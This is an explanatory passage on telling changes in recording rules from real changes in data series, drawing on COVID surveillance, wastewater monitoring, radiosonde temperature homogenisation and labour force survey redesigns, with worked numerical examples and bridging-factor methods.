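Monitoring each input separately can catch changes that don't show up in the predictions. Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to decide which chronically ill patients should get follow-up from a nurse. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's routine monitoring detected a system-wide change in the data. The affected input had too little weight to matter for the predictions, but the same change in a more important input could have altered patients' risk scores. Testing all 48 inputs separately also produces more false alarms.

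Another approach is to train a second model to tell old records from new ones. If it does better than chance on records it has not seen, the two sets differ. After the Boston hospital changed its record system, such a model would have separated the years almost perfectly, because heart rate had a different item code. The inputs it relied on would have shown which fields had changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews a study that used this method to monitor an AI system for diabetic eye disease. The method detected shifts in image quality, patients' other illnesses and demographics, and did better than traditional statistical tests. But it needed more training data, and a hospital that wants an answer within days of a change may not have enough new records.

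None of these methods can show why the data changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) partly addresses this by separating a change in how common a disease is from a change in the images themselves, since the two need different remedies. But recorded disease can rise because more people are ill or because the rule for diagnosing it is new. Case counts are ambiguous in the same way. If infections jumped by 40% overnight and stayed at that level, the CUSUM sums would be 3.5, 3.8 and 4.1, exactly as they are after a change of definition.

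## Telling a recording change from a real one

An alarm shows that a series has moved but not why. Setting aside wrongly included records, the recorded count is C = θI, where I is the number of true events and θ is the ascertainment rate. Suppose C rises from 1,000 to 2,500 a day. Infections may have stayed at 10,000 while θ rose from 10% to 25%, or θ may have stayed at 10% while infections rose to 25,000. Both may also have risen, for example to 15,000 infections and a rate of about 17%. Any course of infections fits the same records if θ varies to match, provided θ never has to exceed 100%. Statisticians therefore call I and θ non-identifiable from these counts, and more counts of the same kind do not help.

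Estimates of the reproduction number have the same limitation. According to *Monitoring the spread of COVID-19 by estimating reproduction numbers over time* (2020), a study of published German case counts, changes in reporting or testing are "indistinguishable from a true increase or decrease in the number of infections". Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, measured the resulting error in a simulated epidemic among a million people. Testing that found a constant 10% of infections did not bias the estimated reproduction number, but an abrupt change in testing criteria on day 40 made the estimate temporarily wrong by up to a factor of two.

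The speed of a rise is weak evidence of its cause. People infected on the same day get tested on different days, so even a sudden burst of infections shows up gradually in the case counts. If counts jump 2.5-fold overnight and stay there, the cause is probably a new recording rule. A rise over three weeks could come from a new rule or from a real increase in infections. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs to know when and where the rule changed, or needs a reference series that measures the same events in a way the change did not affect.

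### Admissions per case

Hospital admissions are the usual reference. If h is the share of infections that lead to admission, admissions are A = hI, and

A / C = hI / θI = h / θ

The number of infections cancels in the ratio of admissions to cases, so the ratio changes only if severity or recording changes. In the running example, 200 of the 10,000 people infected each day are admitted to hospital and 1,000 are recorded as cases, which gives 0.20 admissions per case. If cases rise to 2,500 while admissions stay at 200, the ratio falls to 0.08, which suggests wider testing. If admissions also rise, to 500, the ratio is still 0.20 and the epidemic has grown. If admissions rise only to 300, infections have grown 1.5-fold, and the remaining factor of 1.67 in the growth of cases comes from θ, the share of infections recorded.

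Small places need more days of data to tell the two apart. Suppose a district's daily cases rise from 10 to 25 while its admissions stay at two a day. If the growth were real, admissions would average five a day, but chance alone would still give two or fewer on about 12% of days. After a week, the district would have 14 admissions instead of the expected 35, a gap that chance would hardly ever produce.

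People reach hospital some time after they test positive, and this delay can make real growth look like a change in testing. The table shows a hypothetical example where the delay is exactly seven days and cases rise during the first week.

| | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, either explanation | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Admissions if the epidemic grew | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Admissions if testing widened | 200 | 200 | 200 |
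| Admissions per case a week earlier, epidemic grew | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Admissions per case a week earlier, testing widened | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

On day 7 the two explanations give identical figures. Dividing that day's admissions by that day's cases gives 0.08 in both rows, which might lead someone to wrongly blame testing. Dividing by the cases from a week earlier avoids this mistake, but it can't distinguish the two explanations until day 14. Real delays vary from patient to patient, so the evidence builds up over several days.

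A faster reference would shorten the wait. *Design of effective outpatient sentinel surveillance* (Toh, Runge and colleagues, 2023) simulated one based on people who visit an outpatient testing site within four days of their first symptoms. If this system captured at least 20% of mild cases, it raised an alarm two to six days before hospital admissions did. But the simulation captured a fixed share of mild cases throughout, so it did not test whether the system still works when access to testing changes.

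The larger difficulty is that h can change. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 infected people are over 65, with a 6% risk of admission, and the other 8,000 have a 1% risk. That gives 120 + 80 = 200 admissions. If infections among the younger group then grow to 23,000 and nothing else changes, recorded cases rise to 2,500, admissions rise to 350 and the ratio falls to 0.14. The ascertainment rate is the same as before, but a forecaster looking only at the totals would conclude that it had risen by 43%. Calculating the ratio separately for each age group avoids this error, because it stays at 0.10 for the younger group and 0.60 for the older one.

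Vaccination lowers h within every age group, and a new variant can raise or lower it. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that only 0.47% of infections in England led to hospital admission at the end of February 2023. It also found large regional differences, probably due to age, deprivation and the share of people already infected, so a ratio measured in one region may be wrong for another. But vaccination takes months, so it cannot explain a ratio that more than halves in a fortnight.

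### Three reproduction numbers for one epidemic

Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number*, compared references on real data. They estimated the reproduction number, R, in England's seven health service regions from March to August 2020, once from positive tests, once from admissions and once from deaths. The model was the same each time. It generates each day's unobserved infections from earlier ones:

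I(t) = R(t) Σ_τ w(τ) I(t − τ)

Here w(τ) is the probability that τ days pass between a person's infection and that of someone they infect. The model then spreads the infections over later days, using the typical delay to a test, an admission or a death, and fits the result to the recorded series. A constant recording rate cancels out, as it does in a ratio. The three estimates should therefore agree unless the recorded share changes in one of the series, the assumed delays are wrong, or the series cover groups of people among whom the epidemic is moving differently.

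Estimates of R from different data sources often disagreed. In the North East and Yorkshire, R fell below 1 on 1 April when estimated from admissions and on 22 April when estimated from positive tests. For England as a whole, the estimates from tests and deaths were both 0.83 on 23 May, but over the next 78 days the estimate from tests was on average 14% higher than the one from deaths.

Wider testing is an obvious possible cause, because community testing had opened to everyone with symptoms five days before the two estimates diverged, but a rough calculation suggests that it is not the whole explanation. With an average of 3.6 days between one infection and the next, 78 days is about 22 rounds of infection, and a 14% gap repeated over that many rounds means that cases per death rose more than tenfold. The ascertainment rate cannot exceed 100%, so wider testing alone could explain this rise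 only if England had been detecting fewer than one infection in ten in late May, after community testing had opened. Deaths per infection probably fell as well. People under 50 made up 24% of cases in late March and 77% by late August, which is consistent with such a fall.

The comparison also picked up places where a real outbreak coincided with extra testing. In the Midlands and in the North East and Yorkshire, R estimated from tests swung up and down more often than elsewhere. These two regions accounted for 84% of the regional weeks in which more than 5% of tests were positive, probably because health teams sent extra tests to known outbreaks in places such as Leicester and Bradford.

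In April and May the error seems to have gone the other way. R from admissions rose to a small peak in every region, while R from tests did not. Sherratt and colleagues suggest that outbreaks in care homes were responsible, since residents were more likely to fall severely ill and less likely to be tested at a community site. A forecaster who assumed that the hospital series was distorted would have missed real transmission. In early June 2020 the team had mainly considered infections caught in hospital and the availability of tests as explanations, but they gave care homes more weight as evidence of the outbreaks there grew.

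Sherratt and colleagues could not check whether the delays had changed. Their model used a single fixed delay for both positive tests and admissions, although mass testing may have shortened the wait for a test. *Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* found instead that different sources gave similar values of R after the first peak, with no sign of systematic bias in the case data. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because that study focuses on the lockdown, and Sherratt and colleagues also found rough agreement at national level from mid-April until late May.

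They advise publishing the separate estimates side by side, because an average would hide the disagreement. Sherratt's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Collaborative outbreak modelling for decision support*, adds that combining estimates of R can make an outbreak harder to detect. Keeping the series separate also helps a forecaster looking for a recording change, since the gap between them is the evidence for it.

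### Test positivity

Positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, is available sooner than admissions. Many people read a falling share as a sign that wider testing explains a rise in cases, but the rule is unreliable. In the simulation by Pitzer and colleagues, the number of positive results is p times the number of infections and the number of people tested is n times the number of infections. Positivity is therefore p / n, or 0.1 / 0.5 = 20% at the start, whatever the size of the epidemic. The simulated changes had these effects:

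| What changes | Positivity | R estimated from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Testing gradually finds a larger share of infections | Rises gradually | Slightly too high |
| Testing suddenly finds a larger share of infections | Jumps | Much too high for a while |
| More people get tested per infection, but the share found is the same | Falls | Correct |
| The delay before a result enters the record changes | Stays about the same | Wrong, especially if the delay lengthens |

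In this simulation better detection raises positivity, the opposite of the usual reading. In practice, the direction depends on who gets the extra tests. Suppose 1% of the population is infected and infected people are 20 times as likely as others to get a test. Positivity is then (20 × 0.01) / (20 × 0.01 + 0.99), or 17%. If a new rule invites people without symptoms to test and the factor falls to 10, positivity falls to 9%, although the epidemic is the same size. If infections double at the same time, positivity returns to 17%, so positivity alone reveals neither change.

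Test counts have recording problems too. The number of negative tests California reported rose more than eightfold on 13 March 2020 and fourfold on 4 April, with no matching rise in confirmed cases. *Characterization of test positivity among patients with coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* raises a similar concern about hospital records from several US states, where testing practices differed and kept changing. Positivity is a useful prompt to check what happened to testing, but it is weak evidence about infections.

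### Random-sample surveys

A survey that swabs randomly chosen people avoids the problem because nobody has to seek a test. It estimates infections directly, so dividing cases by infections gives θ without any assumption about severity. Colman and colleagues used the UK's national survey this way.

England's other large survey, REACT-1, sent swab kits to random samples of people aged five and over in 19 rounds between May 2020 and March 2022. *Twin peaks* reports 14 million letters sent and 2.5 million valid results, a response rate of 17.9%. Infected people may have been more or less willing than others to return a swab. If that tendency stayed the same, it would bias the level of the estimate but not its changes, which are what a forecaster needs here.

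Surveys are least precise for small areas. REACT-1 averaged about 132,000 results a round. If 1% of people are infected, that gives about 1,300 positives, enough to estimate the national figure to within roughly 5% under simple random sampling. Spread evenly over 300 local authorities, it gives about four positives each. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* addresses this by combining the survey with ordinary test counts. Its model includes a parameter for how much more likely infected people are to get tested, like the factor of 20 above, and uses the survey to help estimate it. The method did well on seven months of held-out survey data, and its local estimates of R gave some indication of how cases would change one and two weeks later.

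Few countries ran such surveys. For the United States, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* used statewide samples from Indiana and Ohio, the best available at the time. A survey can also end, or its rules can change, so it needs the same checks as any other series.

### A known rule change and the sewers

If forecasters know where a rule changed, they can compare those places with places where it did not. Suppose one region opens community testing and its recorded cases rise from 1,000 to 2,500, while a neighbour that keeps the old rule goes from 800 to 960. If the epidemic grew equally fast in both, that growth accounts for a factor of 1.2 in the first region's rise, and the new rule accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.08.

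A shift in case counts that coincides with a new testing rule may still be real, because governments often change testing rules in response to a surge. On 30 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, Ontario restricted laboratory (PCR) testing to hospital patients, some health workers and other high-risk groups. Peel, a municipality of 1.5 million people, had recorded its highest daily case count the day before. The fall that followed could have been caused by the end of the wave, the new rule, or both.

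Wastewater helps to tell the two apart, because infected people shed the virus whether or not they are tested. If each infection puts an amount s of viral genetic material into the sewers, the ratio of viral load to recorded cases is s / θ. Cheng, Dhiyebi and colleagues (2023) used this ratio in *Omicron COVID-19 Case Estimates Based on Previous SARS-CoV-2 Wastewater Load*, analysing more than 700 samples from Peel's two treatment plants. In the three waves before Omicron, load and cases rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.91) and the ratio did not differ significantly between waves, but the ratio then rose.

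Cheng and colleagues fitted a line to the earlier waves and used it to predict the number of cases that the old rule would have recorded:

| Date | Recorded cases | Predicted cases | 95% interval | Predicted / recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2022 | 1,160 | 7,515 | 2,871–19,672 | 6.5 |
| 21 April 2022 | 170 | 3,170 | 1,224–8,211 | 18.7 |

The lower end of each interval is well above the recorded number, so recording clearly fell. The size of the fall is less certain, because the predictions are too high if Omicron infections put more virus into the sewers than earlier ones did. Successive errors of the fitted line were also correlated, which makes the intervals too narrow. The gap almost tripled between January and April with no new rule, so a single correction factor for 30 December would have been badly wrong by spring.

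*Coupling wastewater-based epidemiological surveillance and modelling of SARS-COV-2/COVID-19* found the same divergence in five Canadian cities. Recorded cases appeared to peak at about the date of the restriction, while the amount of virus in wastewater stayed high or kept rising. The restriction therefore at least partly caused the apparent peak.

Munich has one of the longest wastewater records. In *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking*, Javanmardi, Neusser and colleagues (2026) compared 1,100 samples from April 2020 to April 2025 with reported cases. The ratio of virus in wastewater to reported cases stayed near its baseline while testing was mandatory and rose markedly after the mandate ended in March 2023. It fell back in the cold months, when more people with symptoms saw a doctor, and rose again in spring and summer. The fall in the winter of 2023–24 is partly a result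 of the method, because the researchers used those months to help define the baseline.

The reference series also changed in November 2022, when the Munich laboratory switched to a more sensitive method for samples from the treatment plant, so the researchers analysed the periods before and after the switch separately, each with its own baseline. Samples from another site, which collected sewage from a university hospital, contained little virus, partly because patients in intensive care did not contribute to the sewage. The official data still assigned those patients to that area, and the mismatch would have looked like over-recording of cases.

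The association between wastewater and cases can also weaken for unclear reasons. *Critical Needs for Integrated Surveillance* describes two years of data in which it was close at first, weakened at different times at different treatment plants, and disappeared in the last nine months. Falling ascertainment or changes in shedding could explain this. However, *Evaluation and estimation of epidemic trajectories for SARS-CoV-2* found that in South Africa's Gauteng province, R estimated from wastewater followed the same broad trends as R estimated from cases.

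### Weather balloons: a forecast as the reference

Meteorologists use a more developed version of this test, which replaces the second series with a forecast. Since the 1940s, weather stations have launched balloons carrying radiosondes, instruments that measure temperature at different heights. Sunlight warms the sensors, and in the stratosphere the resulting errors reached several degrees Celsius in the 1960s and 1970s. Whenever a country bought a better instrument, the temperatures it recorded shifted, although the air had not changed.

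Haimberger (2007), in *Homogenization of Radiosonde Temperature Time Series Using Innovation Statistics*, looked for these shifts with forecasts from ERA-40, a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1957 to 2002 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The reconstruction moves forward in six-hour steps. At each step the computer model forecasts the temperature at every station, and the system then corrects the model with the new observations. It saves the difference between observation and forecast. If the true temperature is T, the instrument's error is b and the forecast's error is m, that difference is

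(T + b) − (T + m) = b − m

Subtracting a neighbouring station's readings removes the weather the two stations share, much as dividing admissions by cases removes changes in the number of infections. A new instrument at one station then appears as a lasting step in the difference.

To find the steps, Haimberger compared the two years before each date with the two years after it:

statistic = 730 × [(m₁ − m̄)² + (m₂ − m̄)²] / s²

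Here m₁ and m₂ are the average differences in the two periods, m̄ is their overall average, s is the standard deviation of the daily values, and 730 is the number of daily launches in two years. A step of half a standard deviation gives about 730 × 2 × 0.25² = 91, well above the threshold of 50. Epidemic forecasters rarely have this much data. A step of that size is almost ten times its standard error with two years of data on each side, but only 1.3 times with 14 days on each side.

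When station records documented a change of instrument, the statistic's threshold fell to 31. Haimberger gave such dates a 96% prior probability of a break, compared with 2% for dates with no documented change. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a break are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so the record raised the odds as much as evidence favouring a break by about 1,200 to 1. An epidemic forecaster can treat an agency's notice of a recording change in the same way, though probably with less extreme numbers.

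The program made 6,233 adjustments to the records of 1,184 stations, about one every seven years per station. About 30% of the adjustments fell within two weeks of a documented event. The station at Darwin, Australia, changed its type of radiosonde in May 1987, and the method estimated a step of 2 K there, in line with an earlier study.

Another check, which did not use the forecast, compared readings taken at noon and midnight, Greenwich time. Many stations launch a balloon at each of these times. In much of the world, one flies in daylight and the other in darkness, so a change in the sun's effect on the sensor changes the gap between their readings. Haimberger used this gap to find breaks but never to calculate their size. After the adjustments, the jumps in the gap at Bethel, Alaska, had largely disappeared.

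### Keeping the fault out of the forecast

The method would fail if the forecast had already absorbed the faulty observations. If the forecast absorbs a share a of an instrument's error b, the difference between observation and forecast shows only (1 − a)b. Haimberger therefore used the forecast made before the system used the new observation, rather than the corrected state produced afterwards. Earlier balloons from the same station could still have influenced that forecast, but it also used data from other stations and, in later decades, from satellites.

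French radiosondes offered a test of whether instrument errors spread into the forecasts. Around 1970 their daytime readings in the stratosphere were wrong by about 10 K, and the system had accepted most of them. The observation-minus-forecast series at Stuttgart, just downwind, did not jump when France changed instruments in 1969 and 1972, as it would have if the error had spread into the forecasts. The remote Pacific island of Rapa used the same French instruments and had few neighbouring stations. Its estimated corrections were about 20% smaller than those at Trappes, near Paris, probably because Rapa's own balloons had influenced the forecast.

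Refitting the reference model to the suspect series hides a change in definition, just as refitting hides it from a CUSUM chart, so an epidemic forecaster should leave that series out of the model. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in Peel by predicting cases from wastewater data, using coefficients estimated before Omicron and then kept fixed.

### When the model is at fault

The difference b − m also jumps if the forecast's error m changes, so a flawed model can make good data look faulty. This happened in ERA-40, whose forecasts shifted in 1975, 1976 and 1986 when mistakes in handling satellite data affected the whole system. Such a shift appears at many stations at once, whereas most instrument changes affect one station or one country. Haimberger therefore adjusted a break only if it also appeared in a comparison with the differences at neighbouring stations, which would cancel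 a forecast error. About 30% of the detected breaks failed this or a related test of significance.

Comparison with neighbours does not help if most instruments share a fault. Haimberger adjusted the forecasts to remove their average worldwide difference from the balloon records, in effect treating it as model error, while acknowledging that widespread instrument errors had probably contributed. In the lower stratosphere, the raw balloon records showed cooling of 0.83 K per decade from 1979 to 2004. The corrected records showed 0.66 K per decade, or 0.44 K with unadjusted forecasts. Ignoring the station records or raising the thresholds changed the result by 0.01 K at most. The program found the large breaks reliably, and most of the uncertainty came from the reference forecasts.

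*Homogenization of the Global Radiosonde Temperature Dataset* (Haimberger, Tavolato and Sperka, 2012) describes a second method, developed after critics objected that the first depended on satellites and on the model's assumptions. It still uses the forecast to date each break, but estimates the break's size from the change in the temperature gap between the station and its neighbours. This is the same calculation as the comparison between two regions with different testing rules. It removes the forecast's influence on the size of the correction but works poorly at remote stations, where the weather may have changed differently from the weather at the neighbours. A third version uses the forecast only to allow for that difference. A rival method, described in *Improving quality of global upper-air data with the GCOS Reference Upper-Air Network*, bases its corrections for recent decades on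 a network of high-quality reference instruments, so that errors do not spread between stations.

The corrections are now used in the reconstructions that succeeded ERA-40, but the oldest records are still hard to interpret. *Bias adjustments for the global historical radiosonde network in preparation for ERA6* (Haimberger, Ambrogi and Voggenberger, 2024) shows that the gaps between observations and forecasts grow substantially going back to the early 1950s and 1940s. The researchers are still trying to establish whether this is because the balloon measurements were worse then or because the forecasts had fewer observations to draw on.

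Epidemic models are far less accurate than six-hour weather forecasts, so a forecaster should expect more of the errors to come from the model. One safeguard is to use the same model to forecast a series that the recording change did not affect. Suppose the model predicts 1,000 cases and 200 admissions a day, but schools reopen and infections grow 2.5-fold. Cases reach 2,500 and, after the usual delay, admissions reach 500. Both forecasts are wrong by the same factor, so the rise in cases is not due to a recording change. If wider testing had caused the rise, only the case forecast would be wrong.

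This check can fail when a milder variant spreads. If infections grow 2.5-fold while the risk of admission falls from 2% to 0.8%, cases reach 2,500 and admissions stay at 200, as they would with wider testing. A random survey would distinguish the two, because it would find 2.5 times as many infected people if the variant had spread and no increase if only testing had widened.

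## Rebuilding a consistent history

When a definition changes, the old and new data have to be put on the same definition before a model can learn from both. The next count will follow the new definition, so it usually makes sense to convert the old values and leave the new ones alone. An agency can convert them exactly if it can recount the individual records under the new definition. Otherwise, someone has to estimate the size of the jump by counting both ways for a while, examining the shape of the series, or using another series.

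### Recounting the records

Past figures can be recounted under a new rule only if the records contain the information the rule depends on. Public Health England could apply its 28-day limit to deaths from the spring of 2020 because it held the dates of each person's positive test and death.

Death certificates suit this method well because the original certificates remain available when the coding rules change. In 1999 the United States moved its death statistics from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The National Center for Health Statistics had already coded certificates from 1996 under the ninth revision, and it coded them again under the tenth. Dividing the number of deaths assigned to a cause under the tenth revision by the number under the ninth gives the "comparability ratio", a bridging factor for that cause.

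The preliminary ratio was about 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia and about 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease. The pneumonia count fell largely because the new rules led coders to treat pneumonia more often as a consequence of another illness on the certificate. A state with 1,000 influenza and pneumonia deaths a year under the old codes would therefore record about 700 under the new ones. A forecaster who didn't apply the ratio would see a 30% fall in mortality even if the true death rate had not changed.

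A ratio for each category is enough to convert totals, but it doesn't show which records moved where. *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle* (2023) addresses this problem in a US household survey. Through the 1985 panel, interviewers asked people to describe their job in every round and a coder chose an occupation code each time, so someone who stayed in the same job could appear to change occupation because the coder had chosen differently. From the 1986 panel, the old code carried over unless the person reported a new employer or new activities. The two panels overlapped from February 1986 to April 1987 and represented the same population, so comparing them gives an estimate of how often coders put workers from one occupation into another.

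### A bridging factor and its error

Suppose a health agency counts cases under both definitions for four weeks, while the epidemic is flat:

| Week | Old definition | New definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 9,310 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 10,220 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 9,520 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 7,000 | 10,150 | 1.45 |
| Total | 28,000 | 39,200 | 1.40 |

The bridging factor is 39,200 / 28,000 = 1.40, with a 95% interval of ± 0.10. The four weekly ratios have a standard deviation of 0.065, so the standard error of their mean is 0.065 / √4, or about 0.032. The interval extends about three standard errors either side because the standard deviation is estimated from only four weeks. Eight weeks with the same variability would narrow the interval to about ± 0.05. An interval based on the case counts alone would be 1.39 to 1.41, assuming that every old case also counts under the new definition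 and that each new case has the same independent chance of being an old one. That is far too narrow, because the weekly ratios differ by much more than chance in the counts would allow.

An error in the conversion factor moves every converted value by the same proportion, so a longer history does not average it out. The next table shows forecasts for 14 days ahead in the running example, where the true level under the new definition is 1,400 a day. The autoregression takes its long-run mean from the converted history. The growth method compares today's count with the converted count from a week ago and projects the change forward.

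| Factor applied to the old data | Autoregression | Extrapolated growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,018 | 2,740 |
| 1.30 | 1,304 | 1,624 |
| 1.40 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 1.50 | 1,496 | 1,220 |

Even a factor at the edge of its interval removes most of the forecast error caused by the definition change. An error in the factor pushes the two forecasts in opposite directions. A factor of 1.50 makes the history too high, so the autoregression forecasts a return to 1,500, while the growth method calculates a fall of 7% over the past week and extrapolates it.

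The forecast interval should include the uncertainty in the factor. One way is to draw many factors from the estimated range, convert the history with each, refit the model and pool the forecasts. In this example, if daily noise has a standard deviation of 70, the 14-day forecast has a standard deviation of about 117 when the factor is known exactly, about 121 when the factor's standard error is 0.032, and about 151 when it is 0.1.

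The interval of ± 0.10 covers only the kind of variation seen in those four weeks. For example, if the new definition adds 50% to cases among people under 65 and 10% among older people, then 21,000 younger and 7,000 older cases under the old rule become 31,500 and 7,700, which again gives a factor of 1.40. If an outbreak in care homes then cuts the younger share of old-definition cases from 75% to 40%, the overall factor falls to 1.26. Separate factors for each age group would still be correct.

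Seasonal changes can also make a fixed conversion factor wrong. Suppose that, of the 400 extra daily cases, 200 are genuine infections that rise and fall with the epidemic, and the other 200 are people with colds whose symptoms fit the wider definition. If the epidemic shrinks to 250 old-definition cases a day while colds stay as common, the new count is 250 + 50 + 200 = 500, so the correct factor is 2.0. Multiplying by 1.40 would give only 350. Part of the definition change scales with the old count and part adds a fixed number of cases. A parallel run can separate the two if it covers both a high and a low point in the epidemic, but not if it covers only four weeks at a steady level.

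### Parallel runs

When official statisticians change how they collect data, they prefer to run the old and new methods side by side. The US Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of 60,000 households that produces the unemployment rate, is a well-documented case. In January 1994 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) introduced new questions and replaced paper forms with computers. Interviewers had previously adapted the opening question to the respondent, asking someone who "appears to be a homemaker" whether they had been keeping house.

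From July 1992 to December 1993, a separate sample of 12,000 households answered the new questionnaire. Polivka and Miller (1998) report in *The CPS after the Redesign* that the results suggested the new method would raise the unemployment rate by 0.5 percentage points, raise the share of women who were employed by 0.7 points and lower the share of men by 0.6 points.

In January 1994 the main survey switched to the new method, and the parallel sample switched to the old one for five months. If the new method raised measured unemployment, the parallel sample should now have shown the lower rate, but its rate stayed higher. Something about the parallel survey itself was raising the rate, and the first estimate of the redesign's effect had included this increase. Polivka and Miller suggest several possible reasons: the sample used the design of a crime survey, its interviewers had separate supervisors,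 and people may have behaved differently because they knew they were part of a test.

The swap lets us separate the two effects. Let m be the effect of the new method and p the effect of being in the parallel sample. Before January 1994 the parallel survey differed from the main one by p + m, and afterwards by p − m. Half the difference between the two gaps is m, and half their sum is p. For example, if the gaps had been 0.5 and 0.3 points, m would be only 0.1 points and p would be 0.4.

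Even this calculation assumes that people forget the other questionnaire. In January 1994 three quarters of the households in each survey had answered the other version a month earlier, and any habits they kept would obscure the difference between the two. The calculation also treats both effects as amounts that add to the rate. *The CPS After the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1994), an earlier version of the study, sets out a multiplicative model as well.

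BLS did not use the resulting factors to revise its published history, and offered them only as an aid to people who study long series. BLS (1994) warned users not to compare January's figures directly with earlier months, partly because new population estimates from the 1990 census had been introduced at the same time. In 2004 BLS again left its history unrevised, although new population estimates would have lowered the employment figure for December 2003 by 409,000. It explained that revising every series would take a lot of work and that most would hardly change. A forecaster who used the published employment series would therefore have seen a false fall of 409,000 in January 2004.

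### Two survey transitions in 2026

The United Kingdom is still running its Labour Force Survey alongside an online-first replacement. ONS, the UK's statistics office, extended the overlap partly because people found it hard to describe their industry and occupation online without an interviewer. A first assessment in July 2026 found that the new survey was not ready. In *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, McKeown and Lambert (2026) now expect the switch in November 2027, if a second full assessment in July 2027 supports it.

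They also acknowledge that running both surveys lowers the quality of each. Earlier in 2026 the old survey had too few telephone interviewers and completed fewer interviews than planned. The headline estimates barely moved, but the figures for hours worked shifted noticeably. A long parallel run gives a more precise bridging factor only if the office can staff both surveys properly.

The old survey, which serves as the baseline, has also changed. Its response rate fell and then recovered as the ONS improved the survey, and the mix of people who answered changed along the way. In the three months to August 2026, it showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, whereas payroll records pointed to 92,000 fewer (EconoTimes, *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily*, 2026). A bridging factor measured in those months would reflect the recovery in response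 as well as the difference between the surveys. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes an early attempt to measure the effect of response by linking employees' tax records to the survey's records.

The ONS ran short of time when it made an earlier change to the survey's weights. It modelled some headline series back to 2011 to remove the jump but left breaks in others, including regional unemployment rates and moves between jobs. OSR, the UK's statistics regulator, reports in its *Review of reintroduced LFS derived Labour Market Statistics* (2024) that the break was especially damaging for Scottish and Welsh estimates. In its *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), OSR asks the ONS to publish an analysis of the discontinuities between the old and new surveys.

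Australia avoided running a second survey by phasing in its new system. Its labour force survey has eight groups of households, each of which stays in the survey for eight months. *Modernising the Labour Force Survey* (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2026) describes how the groups moved to the new online system between April and August 2026, after a field test with 2,000 households. Until the last group had moved, some households answered the old way and others the new way each month, which amounted to a small parallel run.

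ABS's *Update on the Labour Force Modernisation and future release plans* (2026) reports no detectable effect on the headline estimates, but sampling error could hide a small one. The ABS puts the sampling error of the unemployment rate at about 0.1 percentage points. If half the sample were on each system, the error of the difference between them would be about 0.2 points, so a single month could easily miss a jump of that size. The households on the new system had also joined the survey most recently, and people tend to answer differently the longer they stay in a survey, so the comparison could confuse the effect of the new system with that of time in the survey.

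The ABS has had less success with the detailed series. It paused its figures on education for 15- to 24-year-olds because people may have started to read a question differently. It also adopted a new classification of occupations and has so far recoded its estimates back to 2014. Industry and occupation figures are now monthly rather than quarterly, but the ABS does not plan to convert the old quarterly figures to monthly ones because there is little evidence of how they varied within a quarter.

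### A step term in a time-series model

Without a parallel run, forecasters have to estimate the jump from the series itself. BLS statisticians tried this in 1994 to check the redesign. In *Predicting the National Unemployment Rate that the "old" CPS Would Have Produced*, Tiller and Welch (1994) extrapolated the old series into 1994 to compare it with the new figures.

van den Brakel and Roels (2010), in *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities*, estimate the jump and the underlying trend together:

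y(t) = L(t) + βδ(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the published figure, L(t) is a trend whose slope can change a little each period, and ε(t) is noise, including sampling error. δ(t) is 0 before the redesign and 1 from then on, so β is the size of the jump. The Kalman filter estimates the trend and the jump, updating both as each new observation arrives. To convert the old data to the new definition, a forecaster adds β to every earlier value. For case counts it is better to model the logarithm, in which case a β of 0.34 means multiplying the earlier counts by e^0.34, or about 1.40.

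Their case was a Dutch survey of social participation and environmental habits. Until 2004 interviewers visited people at home throughout the year. From 2005 they telephoned people with listed numbers, in the autumn only, with a different questionnaire. Budget cuts had ruled out a parallel run, and there were only 11 annual figures, eight before the change and three after.

The estimates changed as new data arrived. With figures up to 2006, the redesign appeared to have raised the share of people who always separate chemical waste by 4.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. Adding 2007 cut this to 3.1 points and raised the standard error to 1.4, probably because the extra year made the trend look less smooth. The estimated jump in the share of people who see their neighbours at least once a week changed less, from 5.0 points to 4.4. Forecasters who convert older figures soon after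 a change should expect to revise the conversion later.

Waiting for a much longer series has limited benefit for estimating the jump. Van den Brakel and Roels simulated 10,000 series at each of three lengths, up to 44 observations, and found that the standard error of the jump fell only modestly as the series got longer. A flexible trend gives little weight to distant years, so most of the information about the jump comes from the observations just before and after it.

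The method's main assumption is that the true level did not change when the new survey began. If it did, the model counts that change as part of β. Adding a related series that the redesign did not affect reduces the risk. Van den Brakel and Roels also allow for a jump that grows over time or differs by season, but warn that these flexible versions absorb real changes more easily, especially with little data after the switch. Without a parallel run or a model, a redesign can create a false trend. When the United States redesigned its National Health Interview Survey in 1997 without an overlap, childhood asthma appeared to decline.

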